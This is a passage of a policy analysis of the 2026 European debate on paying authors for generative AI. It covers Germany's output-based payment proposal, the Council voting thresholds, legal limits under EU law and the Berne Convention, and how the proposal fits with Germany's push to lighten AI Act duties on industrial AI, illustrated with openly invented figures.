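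GESAC (2026) had reacted similarly to the debate in May, saying that Europe cannot build its AI future "on the unauthorised use of creators' works". Weimer said in November that creative diversity must not be a free raw material for the AI industry.

Technology associations appear not to have answered the November appeal publicly by early December. The closest thing to a response from that side came in June, before the appeal, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that promotes pro-technology policies, welcomed the Commission's review. It warned that Europe's choices on AI training and copyright would have lasting consequences for AI worldwide (ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026)).

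AI developers have a reasonable objection to a new payment duty. Those that relied on the text and data mining exception did not expect to pay, and a general duty would treat a company that carefully respected opt-outs the same as one that trained on pirated books. The ministers could answer that nobody had such AI models in mind when the EU adopted the exception in 2019. That is a good reason to review the law, but a weaker one for charging companies retroactively.

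### What fifteen of twenty-seven governments can achieve

A qualified majority requires 55 percent of the 27 member states, which means at least fifteen, and those states must also represent 65 percent of the EU's population. The fifteen signatories just meet the first requirement. The table shows the approximate population share of each of the six known signatories, based on 2025 figures, and how each voted on the last copyright directive.

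| State | Share of EU population | Vote on the 2019 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.6% | For |
| France | 15.2% | For |
| Spain | 10.9% | For |
| Poland | 8.1% | Against |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | Against |
| Austria | 2.0% | For |
| Together | 58.8% | |

The nine others would have to contribute a little over 6 percent. If they were the nine smallest countries left, they would add only about 4.4 percent and the group would fall short at just over 63 percent, but that is unlikely. If the other members of the May group (Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia) all signed, the total would be about 65.5 percent with four countries still to count. Italy, which raised the issue in 2025, has 13 percent and would be enough on its own.

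The fifteen could probably pass a copyright law in the Council. If one of them abstained, another country would have to take its place, because fourteen states are too few, however large their population. If France dropped out, the group's share of the EU population would also fall by 15 percentage points, and only Italy could come close to making up that loss on its own.

A government whose minister signed the call in November might still not vote for the law two years later. Copyright bills normally go to the ministers responsible for the single market, who listen to technology companies as well as publishers. A dispute between Germany's justice and digital ministries could force the government to abstain on a law it had asked for.

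Blocking a law is easier, because it takes only four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Germany, France and Spain together have almost 45 percent, so they would need only one more state. If the Commission proposed widening the text and data mining exception for AI developers, the signatories could block it.

The fifteen states could also turn their appeal into a formal request under Article 241, which requires only fourteen votes. Hesse and Schlinger describe only a joint appeal, which the Commission does not have to answer.

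Even a formal request would not let the fifteen states decide what the bill contains. For most of the procedure, the Council can change a Commission proposal against the Commission's will only unanimously. This rule seldom decides the outcome, because the Commission usually accepts compromises between the Council and Parliament, but it strengthens the Commission's bargaining position. If the Commission's draft dealt only with opt-outs and transparency, the fifteen would have to persuade the Commission to accept a right to payment or win over all twelve governments that did not sign.

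## The German proposal that AI providers pay for what their systems generate

The fifteen states asked for appropriate payment but did not say who should pay or on what basis. Germany suggested an answer in its reply to the Commission's copyright consultation. On 27 November 2026, dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026) reported that the reply proposed a new European payment model. Providers would pay when their models produce content that competes with human works, according to tagesschau's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026). Cornelißen noted a day later that the government had not published the reply. Its details became public through the news agency dpa, which had a copy.

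Justice Minister Hubig had already outlined the idea on 9 November at a copyright conference. She wanted the payment to depend on where the AI generates content, whether or not a work is recognisable in the output. She argued that EU law applies to generation in the EU, wherever the provider trained the model. This would avoid both obstacles that remained after the Munich cases, because a composer would not have to prove that Suno had used a particular song, and nobody would have to sue in a German court over training done in the United States.

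### From the provider to the author

The company that offers the generative service would owe the money. In music, this includes services such as Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*). Users who type the prompts, such as advertising agencies or students, would owe nothing directly.

Lawmakers would need to carefully define Hubig's phrase about where the AI generates content. If it meant where the computer is, a provider could avoid the payment by serving German users from Virginia. Lawmakers would therefore have to tie the payment to users in the EU.

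The provider would pay collecting societies such as GEMA and VG Wort, which would deduct their administrative costs and distribute the rest. The government says it wants to give rights holders a fair share of the value that AI creates in the EU. The reasoning, according to WinFuture's *Geklaute Inhalte* (2026), is that an AI could not generate texts, images or music without first training on large numbers of human works.

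Like the German levy on copying devices, the payment would not depend on proof that anyone used a particular work. But it would need a broader justification than the levy, because a chatbot may write an advertisement that resembles no existing text, while a person who fills a memory card with music copies particular songs.

Only rights holders who release their works for training free of charge would receive money from the common fund. Those who object could still negotiate licences, as Warner Music has done with Suno and Universal Music with Udio. WinFuture's statement that objectors would receive nothing is therefore true only of the fund.

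The condition prevents a record company from selling a licence and then collecting a share of the fund for the same recordings. It also gives authors a reason not to opt out, which Staats had expected nearly all of them to do. The plan is partly an offer to AI companies as well, because more works would remain legally available for training.

It is still unclear whether an author releases a work simply by not objecting. If so, anyone who has put a holiday photograph or a long product review online might have a claim, since copyright protects most of this material. If authors have to register instead, the societies can manage the fund more easily, but people who never hear of it will get nothing.

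### Proof of compliance, wherever the training took place

Germany also wants every provider that offers a model in the EU to prove that it complies with EU copyright law, even if it trained the model elsewhere. It wants rights holders to be able to opt out more easily and to check whether a provider has respected their decision.

That would go further than the copyright policy the AI Act requires, because providers would have to produce evidence that songwriters now have to find themselves.

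EU copyright law does not govern copying in California, so strictly speaking a provider cannot obey or break it there. Lawmakers would have to specify what the provider must show, for example that it honoured opt-outs as if it had trained the model in Europe. Such conditions are normal in product law, where a toy maker in Shenzhen has to meet EU safety standards before selling in Germany. The condition is harder to apply to models that are already on the market. A developer that kept no proper records of what it copied in 2022 cannot produce them now, and Schwarzkopp suspects that it is already too late.

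This duty matters most to authors who opt out, because the German plan's value to them depends almost entirely on whether the checks work. They would have no share in the fund, and if a provider trained on their works anyway, they would have a good claim but, much as today, little chance of proving it without working checks.

Enforcement is also uncertain. A justice ministry spokesman would not say how the government would make Chinese providers pay and referred to upcoming consultations at EU level, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*. A provider that sells subscriptions in Europe has customers and income there, which gives collecting societies and courts some leverage. Payment is harder to enforce when anyone can download the model. If a German design studio runs one on its own computers, the developer in China may earn nothing from it, and it is not clear that the studio counts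 as a provider.

### An example with invented numbers

The press reports on the German reply mention no rate. All the amounts in this example, including the societies' deduction, are invented.

| Step | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| A provider's yearly revenue in the EU | €2 billion |
| Half of it comes from content that competes with human works | €1 billion |
| The provider pays 4 percent of that half | €40 million |
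| Collecting societies deduct 10 percent | €36 million remains |
| A third of this goes to books | €12 million |
| Rights holders have released 200,000 books, with equal shares | €60 per book |

A novelist who holds all the rights to five novels would receive €300 a year from this provider. No AI company is likely to negotiate with a single novelist, so the novelist would otherwise receive nothing. Releasing the books makes sense unless the novelist objects to AI on principle or expects the novels to help generate imitations that take away more than €300 in sales.

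A publisher with 20,000 of these books would receive €1.2 million and have to share it with its authors. If the provider offers €3 million a year for a licence, the publisher will opt out and take the offer. The €12 million is then split among the other 180,000 books, which raises the payment to about €67 per book and the novelist's income to €333.

The provider now pays €43 million instead of €40 million. It would surely argue that the 4 percent should fall when large publishers leave, because it is paying the same amount for fewer books. If lawmakers agreed, the novelist would gain nothing from the publisher's departure.

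The fund would also affect the licence negotiations. It sets a minimum price, because the publisher has no reason to accept less than €1.2 million. But the provider has already paid for every released book and can train on all of them at no further cost, so it will pay extra only for material it cannot get from those books, such as a medical reference library. A publisher of ordinary thrillers might get no offer above the minimum.

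GEMA asked for much more than 4 percent in the licence for generative AI that it presented in September 2024. It wanted 30 percent of a provider's net income, or €300 million on the €1 billion in the example. The comparison is rough because GEMA designed the licence for music. Nearly everything a music generator produces competes with songs, while a general chatbot also does unrelated work, such as answering tax questions and correcting spelling.

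### Four versions of the idea

The idea that AI providers should pay for output is older than Hubig's speech. Staats credits Martin Senftleben with a version published in 2023 and Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, with one from 2025. Staats presented his own version in November 2025 at a conference of the Authors' Rights Initiative. In February 2026, GEMA (2026) told the Bundestag's culture committee that the law had to cover both training and the later use of AI-generated content.

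Cornelißen says Hubig's wording is close to the proposals from VG Wort and GEMA, but he finds no proof that the government took the idea from them. He also points out that the societies would profit because they would manage a potentially large new source of income. That is a fair reason to examine their figures and arguments closely. But Senftleben and de la Durantaye are academics, so the idea did not come only from the societies. The justice ministry also held a conference on generative AI in 2024, and it could have picked up the idea from any of these sources.

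Staats considers it doubtful that an AI-generated text uses a novel in the sense of copyright law if nobody can recognise the novel in it. Some scholars think it does, and Karl Riesenhuber speaks of a collective reproduction of all the works behind the text. Staats sees good arguments for this view but finds it too uncertain to rely on. He would therefore create a new exclusive right over AI output and immediately limit it with a statutory permission, so that nobody has to ask thousands of authors before using a generated text. The permission would come with a compulsory payment.

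He attaches two conditions to the permission. The output must keep a sufficient distance from any particular work, so a near copy of "Atemlos" would still infringe copyright. The provider must also have had a licence for the training.

Staats's second condition is that the payment on output come in addition to a training licence, whereas the government would deny the payment to anyone who has sold such a licence. The versions proposed by Senftleben and de la Durantaye, as Staats describes them, are closer to the government's on this point.

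| Version | Author leaves works open, without a licence | Author has opted out and sold a training licence |
|---|---|---|
| German government | Shares in the payment | Keeps the licence fee only |
| Staats | No share, because the training was unlawful | Receives both |
| Senftleben | Shares in the payment | Keeps the licence fee only |
| De la Durantaye | Shares in the payment | Keeps the licence fee only |

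De la Durantaye considers charging for both training and output to be double payment. Staats disagrees because, under his proposal, the developer would pay for training and the business that uses the system would pay for output. An advertising agency would owe a share of what it earns from generated slogans, but someone who writes a birthday poem with a chatbot would owe nothing.

His answer does not work for the government's proposal, which charges the provider for the output. In many cases the provider also trained the model and would then pay twice for much the same thing, so the government had a good reason to exclude licensed works. Collecting money from a few dozen providers is also far easier than collecting it from every agency and newsroom in Europe.

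Staats and Senftleben also disagree about where the money should go. Senftleben's draft would reserve it for social and cultural purposes, such as support for artists. Staats objects that AI companies earn this money with protected works, so it belongs to the rights holders. According to dpa, the government also wants the money to go to rights holders.

### Deciding what competes with human work

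The government wants to charge only for content that competes with human works. A generated advertising text or illustration clearly does, but Cornelißen thinks it is completely unclear whether program code or a list of software tests does.

The legal argument for including code is strong. EU law protects computer programs as literary works, and companies use AI to write programs that they would otherwise have paid people to write. But no German collecting society represents programmers as GEMA represents composers, so it is hard to see who would distribute their share. Many of the programmers with the best claim also publish their code under open-source licences, so they might qualify for payment for work they already let others use free of charge.

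Excluding code would simplify the payment and spare software companies, but it would also leave out one of the most valuable uses of generative AI. A translator could reasonably ask why competition from AI counts in one profession and not in another.

Even if the payment excluded code, other cases would be difficult. A person who asks a chatbot to shorten an email would never have hired a writer, but the same person might read a short story from the same model instead of buying a book. Nobody can examine billions of answers to identify which ones replace human work, so the law would have to classify whole services. It might count all of a music generator's output as competing with human work, but only a percentage of a general chatbot's, estimated from surveys. German collecting societies and manufacturers already argue over such surveys when they set the levy on copying devices.

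A definition that is too broad could also fail in court. In *Padawan* (2010), the Court of Justice held that Spain could not apply its private copying levy indiscriminately to devices that businesses buy for other purposes. That ruling concerned a different payment, but AI providers would cite it against a flat charge on all their revenue.

Drexl (2025), of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, questions whether AI output can replace human works, since it only approximates them. This may be right as a judgement about art, but it is less convincing for a hairdresser who needs background music and chooses a generated playlist because it costs less. The payment makes sense only if competition means losing customers in this ordinary way, whatever the quality of the output.

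### Measuring each author's share

No current method can measure how much a particular novel contributed to a particular answer. Staats therefore proposes a flat payment based on types of work, an approach he takes from the device levy. If AI companies typically train on novels, novelists as a group would have a claim to payment, whether or not the companies used a specific book.

Even with a way to claim the money, novelists would still need a rule for dividing it. Equal shares per work, as in the example, are cheap to administer but pay the same for a bestseller as for a book that sold forty copies. They also reward quantity, so someone could generate ten thousand short texts with AI, register them as human writing and collect a share for each. Purely machine-made texts have no copyright under EU law, but the society would have to detect them.

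Collecting societies could instead use the data they already have. GEMA knows which songs radio stations play, and VG Wort counts visits to many online texts. But if readers use a chatbot's summary of a news article instead of visiting the page, the article's count falls and so does the author's share, even though the payment is meant to compensate for this competition.

Training data would be a better measure if providers published enough of it. A collecting society could then pay more for works that appear in the datasets than for those that do not. But the summaries required by the AI Act are too general for that. Without better transparency rules, societies would probably distribute the money under their existing plans, under which well-known authors do well. The little-known band would still receive more than it could expect from a lawsuit.

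### How free the choice would be

The proposal would let authors choose between the fund and their own negotiations, but someone else may make that choice for them. GEMA has opted out for its whole repertoire, so its members would get nothing from the fund unless GEMA withdrew the opt-out or let each member decide. Members may disagree about the opt-out, for example if a star prefers a licence and a wedding singer would rather have the fund. In book publishing, the contract may give the decision to the publisher.

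GEMA would have a conflict of interest under the German plan. It sells AI licences for music it has withheld from free training, and it would also distribute money for music its members have released for training. It would cover its administrative costs either way, but it has to advise its members on whether withholding or releasing their music is better.

An opt-out also works only for future training. A photographer who objects in 2027 cannot remove pictures from a model that a company finished in 2025. The model may keep generating images that compete with the photographer's work, and the provider would pay for them, but the photographer would get no share. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing shares on which works were open to training when it took place. This would be fairer, but it would require records that many providers may not have.

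Refusing also becomes less valuable as other authors accept. One novel makes almost no difference to a language model, and a provider with access to 200,000 others has no reason to pay for it. Most individual authors who opted out would therefore make a statement of principle but lose their share. Staats insists that lawmakers respect such refusals. The German plan does so legally, but authors would lose more money by refusing than they do today.

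*Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a statement by Initiative Urheberrecht (the Authors' Rights Initiative) to the same Bundestag committee, calls for both payment and an opt-in, under which AI companies may use only works whose authors have agreed. An opt-in would protect authors who have never heard of machine-readable reservations, because companies could not treat their silence as consent. It would also leave developers with far fewer works, which is probably why the government prefers a system in which authors who don't object are paid.

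Even with these weaknesses, most small rights holders would have a better choice than they do now. A freelance illustrator is currently paid nothing for leaving pictures open to AI providers, and usually nothing for opting out.

### EU law and the Berne Convention

Germany could hardly introduce this model alone. According to recital 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, member states should not provide for compensation when people use works under its text and data mining exceptions. Germany could argue that it is charging for the output and not for the mining, but a court might well see the money as payment for training if only people who allow free training receive it. An EU law could remove the problem, because the EU can change its own directive.

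The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, sets other limits. Exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its author's legitimate interests. A payment helps to meet this test because authors who allow free training would recover some of what they might have earned from it. The payment may therefore make AI developers' exception easier to defend.

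The treaty also forbids countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. Requiring authors to register their works with a collecting society before they share in the fund could look like such a formality. This is probably a lesser problem, since under many European payment rights authors already have to join a society to receive their money.

The Berne Convention could be more awkward for the proposal, because it generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own. If the new payment is a copyright payment, a good part of it would go to American and British rights holders, since much of what AI companies train on is in English. In a 2020 case about payments for recorded music, the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state could not exclude performers from outside Europe on its own authority.

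Lawmakers might try to avoid this by arguing that the treaty does not apply, because the payment covers output that contains no recognisable work. But they would then give up the best reason for paying individual authors. A fund for cultural purposes, as in Senftleben's version, would be easier to reserve for European artists, but a French novelist whose books were used to train a model would have no personal claim on it.

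### Newspapers and answers that replace visits

Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* reports that the government treats media companies separately and wants better protection for them. AI systems search the web for current articles and summarise them in their answers, so readers have less reason to visit newspapers' own sites, and newspapers lose advertising and subscription income.

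Cornelißen writes that the German government is asking only for a review of whether EU copyright law has gaps here and whether press publishers can enforce their existing right. That right, created by Article 15 of the 2019 copyright directive, lets publishers control how internet companies use their articles online for two years, but it does not cover links or very short extracts.

Copyright also does not protect facts. A chatbot that summarizes a newspaper's exclusive story about a minister's resignation in new words may take most of the story's commercial value without copying a protected sentence. Stricter enforcement of Article 15 would not help much. A broader right might, but it could also stop other newspapers from reporting the same news.

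The output payment fits this problem poorly. It pays publishers for letting AI companies train on their articles, but the lost visits come mainly from articles that the system retrieves to answer questions. A newspaper could refuse all training and still lose readers this way. It could also block the search, but then its reporting would not appear in the answers.

The Court of Justice may clarify part of this before lawmakers do. Schebitz (2026), in *Presseverlegerrecht*, discussed an advocate general's opinion on Google's Gemini chatbot and press publishers. Such opinions do not bind the court's judges. If the court decides that an AI summary infringes the publishers' right, publishers will be able to demand licences without a new law. If it decides that summaries are lawful, the gap that Germany wants the Commission to look for will be clear.

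### The government's warning about dearer models

In the same reply, the government warns that new rules could make basic AI models more expensive or restrict their availability. Cornelißen expects providers to pass the payment on to their customers. In the invented example, the €40 million is 2 percent of the provider's EU revenue, so passing it on in full would raise a €20 monthly subscription to €20.40. If the provider instead paid GEMA's 30 percent on the same half of its revenue, the subscription would rise to €23.

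A badly drafted law could charge more than one company for the same text. For example, a German firm that sells a tool for writing advertisements may rent the underlying model from an American provider, and such a law would charge both because both offer a generative service. For copying devices, German law makes importers and dealers liable alongside the manufacturer, but only one payment is due. AI services would need a similar rule.

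The internet industry association eco sees no need for a change. Its *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026) describes existing EU copyright law as a balanced basis for enforcing and exploiting rights. This description is hard to accept for rights holders who cannot find out whether anyone used their work, but more plausible for large publishers and record companies, which can already opt out and sell licences.

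*Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung*, an essay from Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, also argues in detail that AI companies need the payment themselves. It predicts that models will produce flatter and poorer content if they keep recombining the same repertoire, and that they need new human works to reflect current events and styles. Drexl likewise concludes that anyone who wants to promote AI has to promote human creativity. This argument is more persuasive for journalism and music than for code, where developers can generate exercises and let a computer check the answers. Even a company that agrees would rather have its competitors pay for new works, which is a reason to make the payment compulsory.

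The risk to availability comes more from the duty to prove compliance. A provider can raise its prices by a few percent, but it cannot reconstruct records it never kept. It might release a new model in Europe months late, or not at all, if it is unsure what evidence the authorities will accept. Large companies can hire people to document their data, but a small European developer would have to do the same work with far less revenue, unless lawmakers made the duty lighter for small firms.

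## Whether the two policies fit together

In April 2026 Merz argued that European rules were holding back AI in German industry. By November the government was proposing a new charge on the companies that supply AI. So far the government has achieved much more for industry than for authors.

| | AI in industry | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Safety of AI in products, above all machines | Use of protected works to build and run generative AI |
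| Who bears the cost | Machine makers, once new AI requirements apply in 2028; workers, if those requirements turn out weak | AI providers, and their customers if prices rise |
| Who gains | Machine makers, who get more time and deal with one law | Rights holders who release their works; collecting societies, which would manage the money |
| Who leads in Berlin | Digital ministry (Wildberger, CDU), with Merz lobbying in person | Justice ministry (Hubig, SPD); culture commissioner Weimer (no party) for the joint appeal |
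| What Berlin has obtained | Machines moved to Section B; high-risk duties postponed | Support from fourteen other governments for a new law, but no bill yet |

Both policies could affect the same machine maker. It would have lighter AI Act duties for the AI inside its machines, but stronger copyright protection might raise the price of the AI its office staff use.

### Safety rules and payment for works

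One way to reconcile the policies is to treat them as largely unrelated. A faulty sensor can cause a machine to crush a worker's hand, and a music generator can take away a composer's customers. A government can sensibly want the sensor to go through one safety check instead of two and also want the composer to receive some payment.

The CDU, CSU and SPD agreed on both aims before they took office. Their coalition agreement, *Koalitionsvertrag 2025* (SPD, 2025), discusses the AI Act in its chapter on digital policy, in a paragraph that also promotes robotics and industrial AI. The parties promise to work for lighter burdens on business as the EU fills in the Act's technical and legal details. They also want to implement the Act in Germany with little bureaucracy. Copyright appears eighteen pages later, between plans for company law and criminal procedure. There the parties write that authors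 must receive appropriate payment for works "necessarily" used to develop generative AI.

Neither passage refers to the other. The government may be deliberately treating safety and payment as separate matters, but this is an inference from what the policies contain. The agreement is compatible with this inference but does not give it as a reason.

The word "necessarily" suggests that the parties assumed developers would use protected works and wanted them to pay for it, and that they never saw copyright as a way to slow AI down. Weimer's demand for continued lawful access fits this, as does the parties' promise in the digital chapter to give companies better access to data. On this reading, both policies are meant to get more AI into use, and authors are to share in the proceeds.

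Both policies have since moved away from the agreement's wording. Freeing industrial AI from the Act goes further than easing burdens while the EU works out the details, although the parties also promised, more loosely, to adapt Europe's digital laws to the speed of AI's development. Hubig's payment depends on what a system generates, whereas the agreement refers to works used in development. Her payment is still partly tied to development, because only authors who let developers train on their works would get a share.

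Safety and copyright are not fully separate, because the AI Act also contains copyright duties for general-purpose models. A campaign against the Act can therefore affect authors' interests even when its target is the rules for robots. The omnibus gave machine makers relief without removing the copyright duties, which shows that lawmakers can keep the two issues apart if they take care.

The German bill that implements the AI Act is a harder case. In comments to the digital ministry, Initiative Urheberrecht, the umbrella group of authors' associations, complained that the draft left gaps in how authorities would monitor and enforce the Act's transparency duties. The coalition agreement called for the ministry to keep this law light. The ministry could not have met the whole complaint anyway, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and their training data summaries.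 But national authorities have a larger part in enforcing the labelling of AI-generated content. Authors have a practical interest in those labels, which could help collecting societies detect machine-made texts registered as human work if a payment scheme ever starts.

The third overlap is in the digital chapter of the coalition agreement, where the parties list language models built for particular industries among the breakthroughs they want to support. A German company that builds such a model for chemical engineers is developing generative AI, so under the copyright passage it would owe authors money for the works it used. The government has at least recognized that such costs matter, since it warned in its November reply that new rules could make basic models more expensive.

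### American providers and European developers

A less flattering explanation is that the German government favours Germans in both cases. Germany makes many machines, so lighter safety paperwork would help its exporters. The largest suppliers of generative AI are American, so the payment would move money from American companies to German authors and publishers.

The lighter duties for machines fit the industrial policy well. German industry had lobbied hardest for them, and Merz secured them. The copyright policy fits less well because European developers would also have to pay, and some would pay a larger share of their income than their American rivals.

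DeepL in Cologne sells machine translation, and Black Forest Labs in Freiburg develops image generators. Nearly everything these products generate competes with the work of translators, illustrators or photographers. At the earlier example's invented rate of 4 percent, a translation service would owe 4 percent of its EU revenue. A general chatbot provider with half its revenue from competing content would owe 2 percent, because only that half would count.

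The gap widens when measured against worldwide revenue, because the payment covers only content generated for the EU. Suppose the translation service makes 70 percent of its sales in the EU and the chatbot provider 20 percent. The payment would then equal 2.8 percent of the European company's worldwide revenue and 0.4 percent of the American company's. These figures are also invented, but a specialised European developer will usually pay the larger share.

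Requiring every provider to prove that it complies with EU copyright law would help European developers somewhat. A company that trains in Freiburg has to respect opt-outs, while a competitor can train in the United States and rely on fair use. If both had to show that they honoured European opt-outs, the German company would no longer have that disadvantage. Whether this benefit outweighs the payment depends on the rate and on how well anyone can check how a model was trained in the United States.

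A government that wanted to protect its own AI industry would probably have asked for a lower rate for small developers, but Cornelißen's summary of the German reply contains no such rule. Trade law would in any case make an open preference for European companies difficult.

Some of the payment would also go to American and British rights holders. German authors and publishers have somewhat different interests, too. Drexl (2025), in *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, pointed out that publishers and other companies in the copyright industry increasingly use AI themselves, to the detriment of the people who write and draw for them. Drexl would therefore pay only authors. A publisher that replaces its illustrators with an image generator would both buy from AI companies and receive money from them.

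Both policies could also affect Siemens, which threatened to invest elsewhere unless the AI Act changed. It sells an assistant, developed with Microsoft, that writes code for industrial controllers, and it might owe the payment if lawmakers decide that generated code competes with human work.

National interest may still have helped the proposal in Berlin, because a charge on large American companies is easier to defend to German voters than one on German factories. But national interest does not explain the details of the plan, which would be rather hard on Germany's few generative AI companies.

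### The chancellery, the ministries and the two parties

A third possibility is that the government has no single AI policy, only a CDU policy for industry and an SPD policy for authors. The division of offices between the parties suggests this, as does the dispute over industrial AI. SPD lawmakers opposed the sectoral exemptions, while according to Caroli, Merz personally took up industry's cause.

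Copyright does not divide the parties in the same way. Hubig belongs to the SPD, but the joint appeal of the fifteen states came from Weimer, who works in Merz's Chancellery. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on AI and copyright, is a Christian Democrat. Both parties signed a coalition agreement that promises payment for authors and relief for business.

The November reply went to Brussels as the position of the whole government, not just the justice ministry. That normally requires the agreement of the other ministries concerned, so Wildberger's officials presumably accepted the payment or at least did not stop it. They may have got the warning about more expensive models in return, since a digital or economics ministry would want such a warning in the document, but this is a guess.

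Wildberger's public comments that month were about a different issue, a tax on AI. According to a report on the financial site FinanzNachrichten, the minister regarded such a tax as a long-term option at most, because AI first had to come into use (*Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe*, 2026).

These remarks do not show that Wildberger opposes Hubig's plan, because a tax would go to the state and the copyright payment to authors. But if AI should spread before anyone taxes it, the same reasoning implies that it is also too early for a copyright payment that raises its price.

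Authors' groups had noticed the risk of such a split early. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Pressemitteilung zum Koalitionsvertrag vom 9.4.2025* (2025) welcomed the copyright plans a day after the parties presented their agreement. It also welcomed the new digital ministry, but only if the ministry involved the creative sector from the start.

The ministries may soon have to settle the details. According to Cornelißen, the Commission's work programme includes a legislative package, planned for the second quarter of 2027, that also concerns copyright. If the package includes a payment, the German government will need a position on whether code counts as competing content. The justice ministry could leave that question open in a consultation reply, but German officials will have to answer it when they negotiate a law.

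### Bitkom, eco and the authors' groups

The main associations are more consistent than the government, though they take opposite sides. Bitkom welcomed the relief for machines and also opposes new payments for the use of copyrighted works. In July, before the German proposal became public, Bitkom's *Update on AI & Copyright* (2026) advised against "blanket remuneration schemes", central registries and presumptions that a developer used a work. Bitkom argued that voluntary licensing of restricted or especially valuable datasets was growing, partly because of the text and data mining exception, and that there was no need to require permission for lawful data analysis.

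The licensing argument is plausible for a record company or a medical publisher, since the opt-out lets them withhold their works and sell licenses. It is weaker for a novelist, who has no dataset that a developer would negotiate for. Under the German plan, developers could still use the works of everyone who does not object, so analysis would not depend on permission. Bitkom's complaint on this point is a better response to Initiative Urheberrecht, which wants companies to ask first.

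eco, which sees no need for new copyright rules either, cites the federal government's own expert commission on research and innovation. Authors' groups want strict enforcement of the AI Act's transparency duties as well as payment. So Bitkom and eco want few new burdens on AI in either field, authors' groups want more of them in both, and the government sides with industry on one and authors on the other.

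There is a reasonable case for the government's combination. Drexl observes that court orders such as the one GEMA won against OpenAI at first only prevent the use of works, which could hold back AI development. A statutory permission to use works, combined with a right to payment, would let developers keep using them and give authors an income. For a factory that has built its processes around one model, a slightly higher price may be better than the risk that a court forces the provider to change or withdraw it.

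The German plan would reduce that risk without removing it. Authors who opt out could still sue, and a provider whose model reproduces "Atemlos" would still infringe copyright. Industry would get more legal certainty if authors could not opt out, but authors would then lose a right they have now.

Drexl and *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung* both argue that AI itself depends on new human works. This argument is weaker for AI used in factories. A machine builder's model needs information about the company's new machine, and the company can supply the drawings and test reports itself.

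### A machine builder that writes with AI

A hypothetical maker of packaging machines spends €100,000 a year on access to an American general-purpose model. It uses €40,000 of this for writing and translating manuals, €40,000 for control code, and €20,000 for an assistant that gives customers maintenance advice.

The manuals are the most likely to require a payment. Technical writers and translators used to produce them, and copyright can protect a well-written manual. The company needs them in many languages because machinery law requires instructions that users can understand.

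Whether control code would count is still open. Cornelißen notes that this determines whether the payment mainly affects marketing and design teams or also affects software developers.

Maintenance advice probably would not count. When the assistant tells a customer to replace a bearing within two hundred operating hours, it competes with a service technician, whose spoken advice is hardly a literary work. A forty-page repair guide from the same assistant would be more like the manuals.

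The provider is unlikely to sort the company's requests this way. It would more likely pay on a fixed share of its revenue and raise its prices for everyone. The table shows how much more the company would pay if the provider passed on the full cost, both at the invented rate of 4 percent and, as an extreme case, at the 30 percent that GEMA wants for generative music.

| What counts as competing with human work | Extra cost per year at 4 percent | Extra cost per year at 30 percent |
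|---|---|---|
| Manuals only | €1,600 | €12,000 |
| Manuals and control code | €3,200 | €24,000 |
| A fixed half of everything the model generates | €2,000 | €15,000 |

Full pass-through is a fair assumption, since every provider in the EU would owe the payment and none could undercut the others by avoiding it. The levy on copying devices is a precedent. Bitkom's lobby register entry, *Reform des Vergütungssystems für gesetzlich erlaubte Vervielfältigungen nach §§ 54 ff. UrhG* (2024), describes how lawmakers in the 1960s obliged makers of tape recorders to collect a flat charge from consumers and pass it on to collecting societies. Bitkom calls the arrangement makeshift and wants to reform it, but its account of how consumers end up paying is convincing.

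The relief Merz won does not reduce any of these costs. The model that writes the manuals was never high-risk, and a fixed control program is not an AI system just because an AI wrote it. The company benefits from the omnibus only if its machines contain AI with a safety function, such as a camera that stops the cutting blade when someone reaches in.

If they do, the saving could be much larger than the payment. DIGITALEUROPE's estimate of up to €600,000 in the first year is probably too high, but a tenth of that, €60,000, would cover thirty years of the payment at 4 percent on a fixed half of the output, or four years at 30 percent. On these numbers, a typical machine builder still gains overall from the two policies, at least for a while.

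As the company uses more AI for manuals and code, its payment grows, but its saving on safety paperwork does not, because that depends on how many machine models it has to certify. Some of the saving will also disappear when the new machinery requirements apply. If the company's spending on the model rose to €500,000 a year, the fixed-half payment would be €10,000 at the low rate and €75,000 at the high one. The two policies will therefore conflict more if industry takes up AI as widely as Merz hopes.

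If the company sells the maintenance assistant to its customers as a monthly subscription, it offers a generative service itself and might owe the payment directly, rather than only facing higher prices. It might also have to prove that the model complies with EU copyright law, even though another company trained it in California. The machine builder would then have to get documents from its American supplier about the novels and songs in the training data, even if the assistant only gives maintenance advice. Lawmakers could prevent this by placing both duties on the model's developer, but no such request by the German government appears in the reports on its reply.

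Under Drexl's version, the company could owe money even if it used the assistant only internally. Drexl wants authors to share in the revenue of commercial providers and "Betreiber" of AI systems in the country. The German text of the AI Act uses that word for deployers, which include any factory that uses an AI system. Drexl names no rate and does not explain how to calculate what share of a packaging machine's revenue comes from AI.

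The company may also have a claim on the fund. Machine makers have put many manuals online, and developers have very likely trained on them. If those manuals count as released works, their writers, or the company that holds the rights, could ask for a share.

### What an exemption for industry would cost creators

Exempting industrial uses would be the obvious way to protect factories from the payment, but authors would then receive less money. How much less would depend on what factories generate with AI.

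In the earlier invented example, a provider paid €40 million a year, and each released book earned €60. If industrial customers accounted for 10 percent of the competing content, exempting them would reduce the payment per book to €54. At 30 percent, it would fall to €42, and a novelist with five books would get €210 instead of €300. Authors as a group would therefore lose about as much as the exemption saved industry.

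The loss would also fall more heavily on technical translators than on most novelists, because translators have worked for industrial customers such as packaging companies. An exemption would free the customers that replaced them with a model from paying into the fund on which the translators would have to rely.

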